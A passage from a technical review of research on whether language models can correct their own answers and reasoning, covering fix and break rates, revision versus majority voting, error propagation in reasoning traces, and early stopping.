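A test run of a program adds new facts if the result depends on something the model cannot see, such as hidden test cases or the contents of a database. A calculator that divides 126 by 9 adds no new facts, because the two numbers already determine the result, but it does the division reliably.

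Some labels add information that the input lacks, while others follow from it. In the film task used by Tao and colleagues, the text of a review does not completely determine the reviewer's rating, so the true rating is new information. In mathematics, the verdict "wrong" follows from the question, but it still helps a model that has not solved the problem. For example, a model might choose among four options, be right 80% of the time and spread its errors evenly over the other three. It starts with 1.04 bits of uncertainty, and a verdict of right or wrong removes 0.72 bits on average. After the verdict "wrong", three equally likely options remain, so a guess has a one-in-three chance of being right.

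### Checking can be easier than solving

Xu, Zhao and colleagues propose a different measure, called V-information, for readers with limited computing power. V is the set of prediction methods the reader can use. V-entropy is the average cross-entropy when the reader uses the best method in V, and V-information is how much a piece of data reduces it. These are the ordinary entropy and mutual information when V includes every possible method, but when V is smaller, computation can create usable information.

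Their example is an encrypted message. Someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, so in the ordinary sense it contains as much information as the plain text. A reader who can only interpret plain text gets almost no information from the encrypted version and a great deal from the decrypted one. Similarly, an ideal reader learns nothing new about the bakery problem from "9 × 16 = 144", but writing it out may allow a language model to detect the wrong division.

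V-information can't be negative either. Xu, Zhao and colleagues guarantee this by requiring V to include methods that ignore the data, so the reader can always disregard unhelpful data. A language model has no such guarantee, so a bad comment in its context can make its answer worse, whether the comment came from an evaluator or from the model's own review.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives further examples of gains from computation alone. Mathematicians derive new knowledge from axioms, and AlphaZero learned to play games at a superhuman level from the rules alone. *Information, Processes and Games* (2016) likewise concludes that whether computation increases information depends on who is using the result.

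Self-review is most promising where checking is easier than solving. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of making a logical formula true by setting each of its variables to true or false. Consider

(a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c)

If all three variables are true, the last bracket fails. The check also shows what to change, since either b or c must be false, and making b false satisfies the whole formula. A formula with 50 variables has about 1.1 quadrillion possible settings, but checking one takes a single pass. For this reason, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) included satisfiability in their experiments in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* and found large gains on it.

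Nobody has proved that finding a solution must be much harder than checking one. According to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), satisfiability is equivalent to tens of thousands of other problems, and either all of them have a fast solution or none do. The P versus NP question is whether they do, and P ≠ NP means they don't. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) puts his confidence that P ≠ NP at 96%. He lowered it from 97% to 95% when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, then raised it by a point after the proof of a related algebraic result. P ≠ NP would not by itself rule out methods that take less than exponential time, as *Mathematics and Efficiency of Song's CVP Hardness Reduction* (2026) notes.

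*Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch* (2025) assumes that verifying an answer is easier for models than producing one, on the grounds that most people believe P ≠ NP and that models are aligned with most people. This argument is weak because P versus NP concerns how the time needed grows with the size of the problem, and people's opinions about it do not make checking easier for a model. The assumption also fits poorly with Tyen and colleagues' finding that models were bad at locating errors.

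Many answers also lack an easy check. A model can confirm that an assignment satisfies a formula using the formula alone, but it cannot tell from the number 19 alone whether that is the right number of rolls. It can check the division by multiplying. To check whether it should add the 5 rolls, it has to interpret the question again, and it may repeat the same misreading.

### Learning from failed attempts

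In *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026) work out how much a model could gain by criticizing its own failed attempts. They compare a model that keeps its earlier attempts in its context with one that starts afresh each time. If each step is right with probability at most p, a fresh attempt at an n-step solution succeeds with probability at most pⁿ. At 80% per step, a 50-step solution comes out right about once in 70,000 attempts.

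In the theory, the model reflects on each failed attempt and flags one step as invalid, which makes it less likely to take that step from the same point again. Each flag multiplies the step's relative likelihood by e^(−η), where η is the strength of the update. In the Once-More example, the probabilities were 0.6 for 16, 0.3 for 14 and 0.1 for 12. If each flag halves a step's relative likelihood, one flag against 16 leaves 16 and 14 at 43% each, and a second lowers 16 to 27% and raises 14 to 55%. The model has to make this adjustment itself by reading its earlier criticism, because no program changes the probabilities here.

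Flagging an early error is far more useful than rejecting a finished solution, which rules out only that solution. If the third step is wrong and ten steps remain, with two options at each, rejecting that step rules out all 1,024 solutions that could follow from it.

The main theorem in Wolf and colleagues is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a correct solution appears within

T = Õ( nW·m_r + (nW / (p_r·η)) · log(1/γ) + (1/p_r²) · log(1/δ) )

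attempts, where Õ hides logarithmic factors. On a correct path, the model must give the correct next steps a total probability of at least γ. The assumption about reflection is in m_r and p_r: once the same first error has occurred in m_r failed attempts, the model identifies it with probability at least p_r. If these quantities stay fixed, the number of attempts grows roughly in proportion to n instead of exponentially. Unlikely steps also become easier to reach. If the model takes the right step only once in 1,000 tries, fresh sampling needs on the order of 1,000 attempts to find it, whereas the search needs on the order of log 1,000, or about 7. If the probability is zero, no amount of reflection helps.

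The advantage disappears if the model notices only late errors. Suppose that it flags nothing in the first half of an n-step solution until it has eliminated every wrong step in the second half, and that wrong early steps always leave at least two ways to continue. Wolf and colleagues prove that its chance of taking the right first step then does not improve before attempt 2^(n/2), or attempt 1,024 for a 20-step solution. They also show that approving a wrong step lowers the chance of success. Think-with-Me runs this risk whenever its evaluator judges faulty reasoning to be sound.

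The theory assumes that something can recognize a correct solution, since reflection happens only after a wrong attempt and the search stops at a right one. In satisfiability, the model can check a solution against the formula. In the bakery problem, it might reach 19, fail to recognize it as correct, and go on to a different answer. The theorem guarantees that the right answer will be among the attempts, but not that the model will choose it.

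The criticism in the formula could also come from an outside evaluator, which would help to the extent that it identified the first error more often or after fewer failures. If it doubled p_r, the second term of the bound would halve and the third would fall to a quarter. This seems to explain what a good evaluator adds better than the entropy proposition does, because it covers problems whose answers already follow from the question.

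Wolf and colleagues also calculate how strongly the model should respond to criticism. In a simplified setting, each reflection marks either the first wrong step, with probability p_r, or the last correct one. The best update strength is then η = log(p_r / (1 − p_r)). If reflection is right 80% of the time, each reflection should divide the marked step's relative likelihood by four. The ideal reader in the earlier example adjusted by the same factor, from even odds to four to one.

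To test whether models can locate early errors, Wolf and colleagues planted a single error in each arithmetic chain or worked equation solution and asked a small model, Qwen-3-4B-Instruct, to find the earliest wrong step. It named the exact step in a non-trivial share of cases, and a few of its guesses were scattered over later steps. This supports the assumption in an easy setting. In real use the model has to find its own errors, and *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that most models are worse at correcting errors presented as their own. The test also doesn't show whether p_r stays high enough for the theorem to apply as solutions get longer.

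Another test measured how often a small reasoning model succeeded when it continued from different points in its own traces on the 2025 AIME. The success rate generally rose along traces that ended in the right answer and stayed low and erratic along the others. This only weakly supports the theory, because traces selected for ending correctly would tend to show such a rise anyway. Most self-corrections changed the success rate little, some lowered it, and a few raised it substantially.

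The theorem also requires that the model never resume from a step it has already flagged. Wolf and colleagues found that current reasoning models often break this rule and loop, which accounted for many of the models' failures. An outside program can enforce the rule by deleting the rejected text, as interwhen does.

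## Experiments on revising finished answers

In the usual test of self-correction, a model answers a question, then sees the question and its answer again with an instruction to revise. Some researchers have the model write a critique of its answer before revising. With no outside feedback, any change comes from the model and the wording of the prompts.

Accuracy fell in most early experiments of this type. Results from two 2026 studies conflict on whether it still does, partly because their models started from very different levels of accuracy.

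### When a second answer helps

Let a be the share of first answers that are right. The fix rate is the share of wrong answers that revision makes right, and the break rate is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Since wrong answers make up 1 − a of the total,

accuracy after = a + (1 − a) × fix rate − a × break rate

Revision therefore raises accuracy only if

fix rate / break rate > a / (1 − a)

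To improve its accuracy by revising, a model that starts at 50% only has to fix wrong answers at a higher rate than it breaks right ones. A model that starts at 90% has to fix wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it breaks right ones. Suppose it gets 10 of 100 questions wrong and fixes 3 of those 10. Breaking 3 of the 90 right answers would cancel the gain, and breaking 5% of them would lower accuracy to 88.5%.

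Results that Stav and colleagues report for Claude Haiku 4.5 fit the formula. On the multiple-choice part of BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the model got 35.00% right at first. Revision fixed 12.75% and broke 13.25%, both as shares of all questions:

35.00 + 12.75 − 13.25 = 34.50

Revision corrected 19.6% of the initially wrong answers, which made up 65% of the total, and made 37.9% of the initially right answers wrong, which made up the other 35%. The ratio of the fix rate to the break rate is 0.52, slightly below the 0.54 needed for accuracy to stay the same.

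In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) applied the same accounting to 29 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In two of the tests, the model fixed 35% of its wrong answers, but accuracy rose in one and fell in the other. Llama-3.1-8B started at 17.4% on the school arithmetic of GSM8K and gained 25.5 points, even though it broke 19.1% of its right answers. Llama-3.1-70B started at 89.3% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. It broke only 5.4% of its right answers but lost 1.1 points, because it had far more right answers to break than wrong answers to fix.

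If a question has only one right answer, changing a correct answer always makes it wrong, while changing a wrong answer may only produce another wrong one. With four options, a random change fixes a wrong answer one time in three. A model that starts at 80% accuracy and picks its replacements at random would therefore have to change wrong answers more than 12 times as often as correct ones to improve its accuracy.

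### Early results and hidden labels

By 2023 several papers had reported large gains from self-correction, including about 7 points on GSM8K and 15 on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Huang and colleagues found that these gains depended on the answer key. After each attempt, a program compared the answer with the key and told the model to revise it only if it was wrong. Correct answers were never revised, so the break rate was zero and accuracy could not fall.

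They ran the tests both ways, with up to two rounds of critique and revision:

| Model and test | First answer | Revised with the key | Revised twice without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Random guessing would do nearly as well as GPT-3.5's best result on CommonSenseQA. Each question has five options, so a program that replaced each answer marked wrong with an untried option would fix half the errors within two rounds and reach about 88% accuracy.

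When GPT-3.5 revised its answers without the answer key, it lost almost half of its accuracy on CommonSenseQA. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look somewhat relevant, so a prompt to find problems pushes the model towards one of them. The size of the loss also depended on the prompt's wording. After one round on GSM8K, GPT-4-Turbo fell from 91.5% to 88.0% when asked to report any serious problems, but only to 91.0%, a difference of one question out of the 200 tested, when asked to verify the answer and explain.

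Huang and colleagues also found a problem with some first prompts. In one of Madaan and colleagues' tasks, the model had to write sentences using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt did not clearly require all of them. The feedback step then prompted the model to add the missing ones, and coverage rose from 44.0% to 67.0%. When Huang and colleagues asked for all the concepts at the outset, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% on its first try, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%.

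Kamoi and colleagues looked for both flaws in the literature up to May 2024. They concluded that no major study had shown models correcting themselves through prompting alone on general tasks under fair conditions. The exceptions were tasks whose answers are unusually easy to check, such as naming politicians born in New York, where the model can verify each name separately. Correction worked with reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running a program, and in models trained for it on large datasets.

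They consider a comparison fair only if the first answer is the best the system can produce with the resources available for revision. A system that searches the web only when revising may improve its answer simply because it didn't search the first time. Such a comparison can still show that the final system is useful, but not that it can correct a well-prepared first answer.

### People improved where models did not

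Tao and colleagues gave people and models the same questions and the same instructions for revising. The people were non-expert annotators, about 10 to 15 for each dataset. One task was to rate film reviews from 1 to 10. In another, they saw a mathematics question with a chosen answer, possibly a wrong one, and picked which of four explanations best matched it. The third task asked about the order of events in a text. The table gives results before and after self-revision for the models, and the averages that the study reports for people:

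| | Film ratings, squared error (lower is better) | Mathematics, % right | Order of events, % right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large | 1.76 → 1.86 | 75.0 → 74.3 | 45.6 → 46.4 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2.01 → 2.24 | 77.6 → 77.5 | 49.2 → 48.4 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 1.59 → 2.06 | 82.9 → 81.5 | 53.6 → 54.8 |
| GPT-4o | 1.76 → 2.02 | 80.1 → 78.7 | 52.8 → 52.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.79 → 1.94 | 94.8 → 95.3 | 53.6 → 52.0 |
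| People, average | 2.43 → 2.00 | 83.0 → 88.0 | 38.2 → 40.0 |

Every model's film ratings got worse after revision. People's ratings improved, but they started out worse than any model's and ended up only about as good as the models' revised ratings. The mathematics comparison is cleaner because people and Claude both started at 83%. After revision, people gained five points and Claude lost more than one.

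In the study's figures on annotator agreement, the second pass combines people who revised their own answers with people who revised somebody else's. If the averages in the table do the same, the human gains are harder to interpret, because some people could see another person's answer, which is outside feedback.

Tao and colleagues also compared each model's revisions with fresh answers to the same questions, over ten runs. Revised answers were significantly worse than fresh ones for all five models on film ratings, and for Claude on mathematics. Claude did significantly better when revising on the order of events, although they write that no model gained significantly from revising. It scored 54.8% when revising and 53.0% when answering afresh, a difference large enough to remain significant after correction for the 15 comparisons they made.

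In further trials, people revised models' answers, and models revised answers from people and from one another. People's revisions almost never made answers worse overall, even when a model's film ratings had been better than their own. Models mostly made one another's film ratings worse but improved people's ratings, which were weaker to begin with. On mathematics, only DeepSeek-R1, the strongest of the five models, improved answers from a broad range of sources. A model's revision seems to help mainly when the model is better at the task than the person or model that gave the first answer.

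The models had some ability to detect their errors, since in mathematics they changed wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones. As the accounting shows, even a ratio this large can produce no gain in accuracy if too many of the new answers are also wrong. Tao and colleagues measured the quality of the new answers separately by telling each model whether its original answer was right. DeepSeek-R1 then fixed 41.3% of its errors and Claude 37.2%. GPT-4o fixed 33.4%, which matched a random choice among the three remaining options, and Mistral and Llama fixed only about 17%. Much of the benefit for the weaker models came from leaving right answers alone, since all five models kept at least 97% of their right answers when told they were right.

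Two newer models did not improve on the mathematics task. Averaged over five runs, GPT-5-mini fell from 96.8% to 96.4% and GPT-5.2 from 84.2% to 83.1%. Starting from 96.8%, GPT-5-mini would have needed a fix rate more than 30 times its break rate to improve.

### Gains on problems that are easy to check

Stav and colleagues chose tasks where they thought a second pass might help, either because the answer is easy to check or because more thought or a second opinion can improve it. When they pooled results from the five models they tested, revision produced significant gains on every benchmark.

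Revision raised accuracy most on satisfiability formulas. Mistral Large went from 34.6% to 65.0%, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite from 60.7% to 82.9%, DeepSeek V3.1 from 78.6% to 92.7%, Claude Haiku 4.5 from 75.6% to 93.6% and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%. On average, revision removed about 66% of the original errors, and it changed right answers to wrong ones on at most 2.1% of the questions for any model. The revision prompt included an instruction to go through the formula clause by clause, which is a reliable check if the model does it accurately.

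To test whether ease of checking explained gains elsewhere, Stav and colleagues had two other models score the 23 tasks in BBEH on how easy an answer is to verify. Gains rose with these scores, with a rank correlation of 0.65 (1 would be a perfect match). Word sorting, which is easy to verify, gained 7.9 points, while film recommendation, which is hard to verify, lost 4.3. But the pattern is loose, and the largest gain, 16.2 points, was on logic puzzles that scored only 36 out of 100 for ease of checking. Gains also rose with the amount of reasoning a task needs, with a correlation of 0.54.

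Some of the other gains are weak evidence of error correction. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 11.0% to 13.5% even though it changed 77% of its right answers to wrong ones. It started with so few right answers that fixing 12% of the wrong ones outweighed the loss. Random guessing would also score above 11% on questions with fewer than nine options, so almost any reshuffling of the answers might have helped.

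Claude was also the exception in Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue that points to several target words. Claude replaced its first clue 98.7% of the time, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

### Why the two studies disagree

Starting accuracy accounts for some of the difference. On Tao and colleagues' mathematics task, the five main models started between 75% and 95%, so the fix rate had to be 3 to 18 times the break rate to avoid lowering accuracy. On Stav and colleagues' tasks other than satisfiability and the word games, four of the five models started between 9.5% and 42%, where revision can help even if the break rate is higher than the fix rate. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite started at 42% on BBEH's multiple-choice questions and gained 5.75 points by fixing 27% of its wrong answers and breaking 23% of its right ones. If it had started at 80% with the same rates,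 it would have lost 13 points. The rates would probably change on easier questions, but perhaps not by enough to turn that loss into a gain.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because the models in Tao and colleagues' study also gained little when judging the order of events, where they started near 50%. The task also matters, since a model can check the answer to a satisfiability problem but not a film rating. Zhang's results vary by task too. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ's reading questions, but for only 10 of 28 on arithmetic and 9 of 26 on problems about inferring causes from correlations.

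When a question depends on specialist knowledge, a model has little to check its answer against. In *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?*, Zhan, Cui and Zhang (2026) let GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini review their answers up to ten times. Both models' scores rose by about a point on questions from US licensing exams and fell by about two on questions about research abstracts. On Spanish specialist exams, GPT-4o got two fewer of the 244 questions right, and GPT-4o-mini's score did not change. Additional rounds did not reliably help, and GPT-4o rarely used them because it accepted its first answer more than 85% of the time.

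Prompt wording also affected the results in the two 2026 studies. Tao and colleagues told the model that the earlier answer came from another annotator, asked it to agree or disagree, and asked for only a sentence or two of explanation. When they instead told it to revise only if it found a specific error, it changed far fewer film ratings, and the losses shrank but did not disappear. Zhang compared five instructions on BoolQ, across 11 models with the same first answers. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request to double-check lowered it the least, and instructions that pressed the model to switch lowered it more.

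Stav and colleagues' prompts may have favoured revision on BBEH. The first prompt cast the model as "a precise short-answer engine", while the revision prompt allowed it to think step by step. Some of the gain could therefore come from having room to reason for the first time, which would also explain why tasks that need more reasoning gained more. Stav and colleagues checked that the revision prompts contained no new facts or labels, but that check doesn't rule out an effect from allowing the model to reason. This objection is weaker for satisfiability, where the first prompt also told the model to analyse the formula.

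A similar problem may affect Zhang's largest gain. Llama-3.1-8B's first score of 17.4% on school arithmetic looks too low, since Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, measured the same model at 46.4% on MATH500, whose problems are harder. Something in the set-up, such as the required format or a length limit, probably lowered the first score. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separates changes in the content of answers from changes in their format, such as whether a program can extract the final answer. In models of up to 12 billion parameters, format accounted for most of the apparent effect of self-correction. Provisional results were the same for a much larger model that uses about 55 billion parameters at a time.

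Differences between the models are harder to separate from these other factors. Most of Tao and colleagues' models date from 2024, and Stav and colleagues' are newer, but GPT-5.2 also failed to gain under Tao and colleagues' prompts. Gemini Pro, the strongest model in Stav and colleagues' study, gained only one or two points on BBEH and Humanity's Last Exam. Neither study includes a model released in the second half of 2026. Zhang's study appeared in September 2026 but covers only open-weight models, not the leading commercial ones. The accounting suggests that a stronger model will have less to gain on tasks it already does well, though it may also be better at leaving right answers alone.

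Neither study tests prompts that tell a model the work is its own. In the word games, Stav and colleagues attributed the earlier guess to "another player", and elsewhere they called it a proposed answer or a previous attempt. Chen and colleagues found that models reject planted errors more readily under an outside label, so both studies may overstate how willing a model is to change work it recognizes as its own. Both studies also leave out comments that explain an error. Models were told, at most, whether their answer was right, or what another annotator or model had answered and why.

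### Deciding when to revise

If revision helps on some questions and hurts on others, a system could try to revise only where revision is likely to help. Zhang trained small programs, called gates, to decide when to revise based on features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence. Training a gate requires questions with known answers, but the gate then runs without an answer key.

On BoolQ, revising every answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only the answers chosen by the gate raised it to 86.0%. On the causal problems, Qwen3-Coder-30B went from 56.1% to 83.7% when it revised every answer, but stayed at 56.1% with the gate. For each combination of model and task, Zhang also had a program choose between never revising, always revising and using the gate. The chosen policy was still less accurate than the first answers in 10 of 82 cases.

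Zhang calls these results exploratory because the surviving records are not enough to confirm in every case that the gate was built without the test questions. The 86.0% figure in particular may be too high.

A simpler safeguard is to keep the first answer unless the model outputs an explicit request to change it. Under this rule, OLMo-3-7B got 533 of 1,319 arithmetic problems right both before and after revision. Revision did not change whether any answer was correct.

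### Revision compared with voting

Each revision requires at least one more run of the model, or two if the model also writes a critique. The model could instead use those runs to attempt the question again from scratch, and a program could pick the most common answer. This method, called majority voting or self-consistency, works well when correct attempts agree and mistaken ones give many different answers.

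Huang and colleagues argued that self-correction should have to beat voting at the same cost. They tested multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own. With three copies of GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, where a single answer was right 76.7% of the time, the results were:

| Responses generated | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5% | not applicable |
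| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% |

Debate improved on a single answer, but voting improved on it more. The second round of debate added nothing, while three more votes added almost three points. Ordinary self-correction did even worse compared with voting. After one round of critique and revision, which takes three runs, a slightly different version of GPT-3.5 scored 75.1%, compared with 82.5% for three votes.

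Neither of the two 2026 studies makes this comparison. Tao and colleagues compared a revision with a single fresh answer, and Stav and colleagues used no repeated sampling. For satisfiability, an even stronger alternative to voting would be to have a program test several attempts against the formula and keep any that works. The tests would take little compute and would never discard a correct answer.

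Bilal and colleagues combined the two methods. Their system generates eight solutions, puts each through four rounds of rewriting, critique and correction, and then takes a vote. They did this because, they argue, additional samples become repetitive. On the 2024 AIME, increasing the number of attempts from 2 to 32 raised the number of distinct lines of reasoning only from about 1.2 to 2.5. On MATH500, their method scored 81.6% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 79.0% for a plain vote among eight solutions. With the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, it scored 58.0% against 29.4%.

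However, the revision method uses far more computation than the plain vote, as Bilal and colleagues acknowledge. Generating eight solutions and putting each through four rounds of three steps takes 104 runs of the model, compared with 8 for the plain vote. A vote among 104 solutions might close some of the gap in results, but the repetition they measured suggests it would not close all of it.

They also had the model correct its solutions without a critique. The 1.5-billion-parameter model still reached 55.6% on MATH500, so the critique accounted for only 2.4 of the 28.6 points gained over plain voting. Most of the improvement came from repeated rewriting, which may have repaired the format of the small model's answers as well as their content.

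## Studies of errors and reflection inside the reasoning

Experiments on finished answers show whether a second answer is better than the first, but not what happened in between. To find out, some researchers label the errors and checks in reasoning traces that models wrote unaided. Others plant an error in a trace and let the model continue, so they already know where the mistake is.

### How one error leads to others

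A reasoning model often reaches an answer and then solves the problem again, sometimes several times, before it replies. In *FoE* (short for "forest of errors"), Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied the errors in these successive solutions.

To build a forest, they had a strong commercial model mark every error in a trace. A language model then compared each error with the earlier ones, starting with the nearest, and scored from 1 to 5 how directly each earlier error had caused it. The first to score at least 4 became the later error's parent. An error without a parent became the root of a new tree. In the bakery problem, the wrong division in step 3 would be a root, and the wrong total in step 4 would be its child.

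Four human experts scored 500 of these pairs. The labelling model's labels for whether a link existed matched theirs in 94% of cases, about as often as the experts agreed with one another. This supports the links between errors, but not the marking of the errors themselves, and the labelling model seems to have marked too many. On MATH500, Qwen3-8B's first solutions contained an average of 3.9 trees with 5.6 errors each, or roughly 22 errors per solution, yet the model answered 95.9% of the problems correctly. Either most of the marked errors had no effect on the answer, or the labelling model counted sound steps as errors. By the same count, later solutions contained about twice as many errors.

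Jiang and colleagues also corrected some of the errors. When they fixed an error but left its parent in place, the parent produced a new error within 15 decoding steps in 84% of cases. When they fixed the root, the tree ended up with 0.42 times as many errors as in an unedited copy of the trace. So it matters which error an evaluator corrects. Telling the model that the 21 in step 4 is wrong leaves the 16 from step 3 in the context, where the model can use it again.

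### What later solutions add

Jiang and colleagues then compared first solutions with later ones, using five models on the 2025 AIME and the hardest part of GPQA. Their table leaves out cases where both solutions were right. In the remaining cases for Qwen3-8B on the AIME, both were wrong 79.1% of the time, only the first was right 15.5% of the time, and only the later one was right 5.4% of the time. Later solutions therefore fixed 6.4% of the wrong first solutions (5.4 out of 84.5). Across all ten pairings of a model and a test, this fix rate ranged from about 1% to 8%.

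Spoiled solutions outnumbered repaired ones in every pairing, by a factor of 1.8 to 24. The highest share of spoiled solutions was 21.2%, which Jiang and colleagues incorrectly describe as the probability that later solutions mislead a model that was right at first. The total used to calculate this share omits every case in which a right solution stayed right, and that probability cannot be calculated from the table.

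Another of their experiments suggests that later solutions mostly waste computation and do little damage to final answers. Qwen3-8B's overall accuracy on the AIME is 61.1%. If its final answer always followed the later solutions, the shares in the table imply that stopping after the first solution would raise accuracy by about four points. When they stopped the model early, its accuracy rose by only 0.2 points. Over seven models and five tests, early stopping never changed accuracy by more than 0.2 points, and it saved between 30% and 64% of the tokens. Presumably, models often keep a right first answer even after a later attempt goes wrong.

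Even these figures need some caution, because several of those for early stopping, including 61.3%, cannot come from the runs that Jiang and colleagues describe. They say they averaged three runs on the AIME, which has 30 problems, so accuracy can only change in steps of about 1.1 points, and these figures fall between steps.

In a test of stability, the model was given solutions that had reached the right answer, cut off at various points, and finished each one 100 times. The new endings were wrong 0.7% of the time when the cut was in the first solution to a problem, compared with 18% when it was in a later one. Problem difficulty may explain part of this gap, since models probably write more solutions for harder problems.

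### RED

Jiang and colleagues turned these findings into a method called RED, for "refine first and discard subs", where "subs" are the subsequent solutions. RED improves the first solution using a step similar to the suppression step in Once-More. When the model's choice of words becomes both uncertain and erratic, the program adds the sentence "No, I made a mistake." on a side branch, checks which tokens the model would favour next, and makes those tokens less likely in the real trace.

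The program regularly prompts the model for an interim answer, using four different wordings and taking 12 samples for each. It ends the reasoning if at least 60% of the samples for each wording agree and the agreed answer is the same for all four wordings.

RED raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 61.1% to 63.3%, or two more right answers in 90 attempts, and halved the number of tokens. The largest gain on any test was 5.6 points. Early stopping alone left accuracy almost unchanged, so the improvement seems to depend on the changes to the first solution.

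Jiang and colleagues also report that RED roughly halved the number of error trees, but those figures are questionable. For all three models and every method they compared, each measurement on MATH500 is about 0.6 times the corresponding one on the AIME, and each measurement on GPQA is about 0.75 times the AIME one. Separate measurements would not normally have such constant ratios.

### Telling the model that it has made a mistake

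In one test, which comes close to mid-generation feedback, Jiang and colleagues inserted a prompt into Qwen3-8B's traces to signal an error that the model had made in the first 20% of its reasoning. They sorted the responses into three types. In a true correction, the model found the error and fixed it. In a refusal, it denied the error or left it alone. In a fake correction, it changed the wording but kept reasoning from the same wrong idea. In the bakery problem, a fake correction might state that step 3 should be 14 and then still add the 5 rolls to 16.

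| When the signal arrived | True correction | Fake correction | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the first solution | 67.1% | 32.4% | 0.5% |
| During later solutions | about 5% | 64.2% | 31.1% |

The model was therefore much less likely to use feedback once it had finished its first solution. Between the first solution and the last, the number of its own checks also fell by 62.5%, and they became shallower.

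All the errors came early in the trace, so a later signal was also further from the error, with more text built on it. The test can't separate the effect of that distance from the effect of having already reached an answer. Both explanations favour giving feedback soon after an error, and both would be reasons to delete the faulty text, as interwhen does, instead of only adding a comment after it. However, the model wasn't specially trained to respond to such signals, so a model trained on inserted comments, like the one in Think-with-Me, might do better.

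### Reasoning on after the answer has settled

Methods that stop early rely on the idea that reasoning is worth little once the answer has settled. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, tested this on Qwen3-1.7B with 387 questions, almost all from GSM8K and chosen to include many that the model often fails. At every paragraph break, a program asked the model for its current answer. When four answers in a row agreed, it counted the answer as settled. This typically happened after about 540 tokens. The program then continued from exactly the same text in several ways:

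| What happened next | Accuracy | Further reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The program returned the settled answer | 39.5% | 0 |
| The model stopped reasoning and wrote out an answer | 49.4% | 0 |
| The model reasoned on as usual | 53.2% | 2,388 |
| The model reasoned on with fewer checks | 53.0% | 588 |

Returning the settled answer scored 13.7 percentage points lower than letting the model continue reasoning. The model recovered about ten of those points just by writing out its answer, probably because writing out a solution is itself a form of reasoning. The extra reasoning in the trace added 3.9 points, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 7.3.

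This experiment stopped at a different place from the one in *FoE*, so its result does not necessarily contradict the *FoE* results on early stopping. Four matching guesses from a very small model are weaker evidence than a completed solution, and about 60% of the settled answers here were wrong. As in the revision experiments, starting accuracy was low, so there were more wrong answers to fix than correct ones to break.

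The last row of the table shows VERS itself, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations (the internal numbers it computes as it processes text) at paragraph breaks. The vector makes the model more likely to continue the solution than to start another check. This removed 75% of the later reasoning and changed accuracy by 0.3 points, with an interval from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of 2.7.

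Most individual checks don't change whether the answer is right. In 1,000 traces on harder mathematics problems, Vitenko asked the model for its answer before and after each episode of doubt. About 1.8% of the episodes turned a wrong answer into a right one, and roughly 1% did the reverse. In about 41% the answer was right both times, and in most of the rest it stayed wrong. But a trace can contain dozens of episodes, so the rare corrections add up. Removing checks with VERS did not reduce accuracy on the easiest problems in MATH500 but reduced it by 8.2 points on the hardest. This would be expected if harder problems need more of their checks, although Vitenko notes that the steering may do damage in other ways.

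Vitenko trained a small classifier on the model's activations to predict at each paragraph break whether a useful check was about to begin. It scored 0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But when Vitenko used it to choose which checks the program should leave alone, accuracy was no better than when the program left the same number of places alone at random. It is similarly hard to tell, while the model is still writing, where outside feedback is most needed.

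### The same error under two names

When a model leaves an error uncorrected in a natural trace, it may lack the knowledge to correct it, or it may have the knowledge and fail to use it. *Self-Correction Bench* separates these explanations by placing the same wrong text either at the end of the model's own unfinished reply, which the model then continues, or in the user's message, to which the model writes a new reply. If the model corrects the user's error but not its own, it must have had the knowledge.

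The blind spot is the share of this ability that disappears when the error is the model's own:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error / accuracy after the user's error)

If a model reaches the right answer in 60% of cases when the user made the error, but in only 30% when the model appears to have made it, the blind spot is 50%. The average across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. For two commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, it was 52.5% and 41.4%.

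The table gives average accuracy for three kinds of planted error. The last column shows what happened when the program added the single word "Wait" after the model's own error:

| Planted error | User's error | Own error | Own error, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip in a trivial question, such as 1 + 1 = 3 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| Faulty step in a school arithmetic solution | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
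| Error from a real model's solution to a harder problem | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

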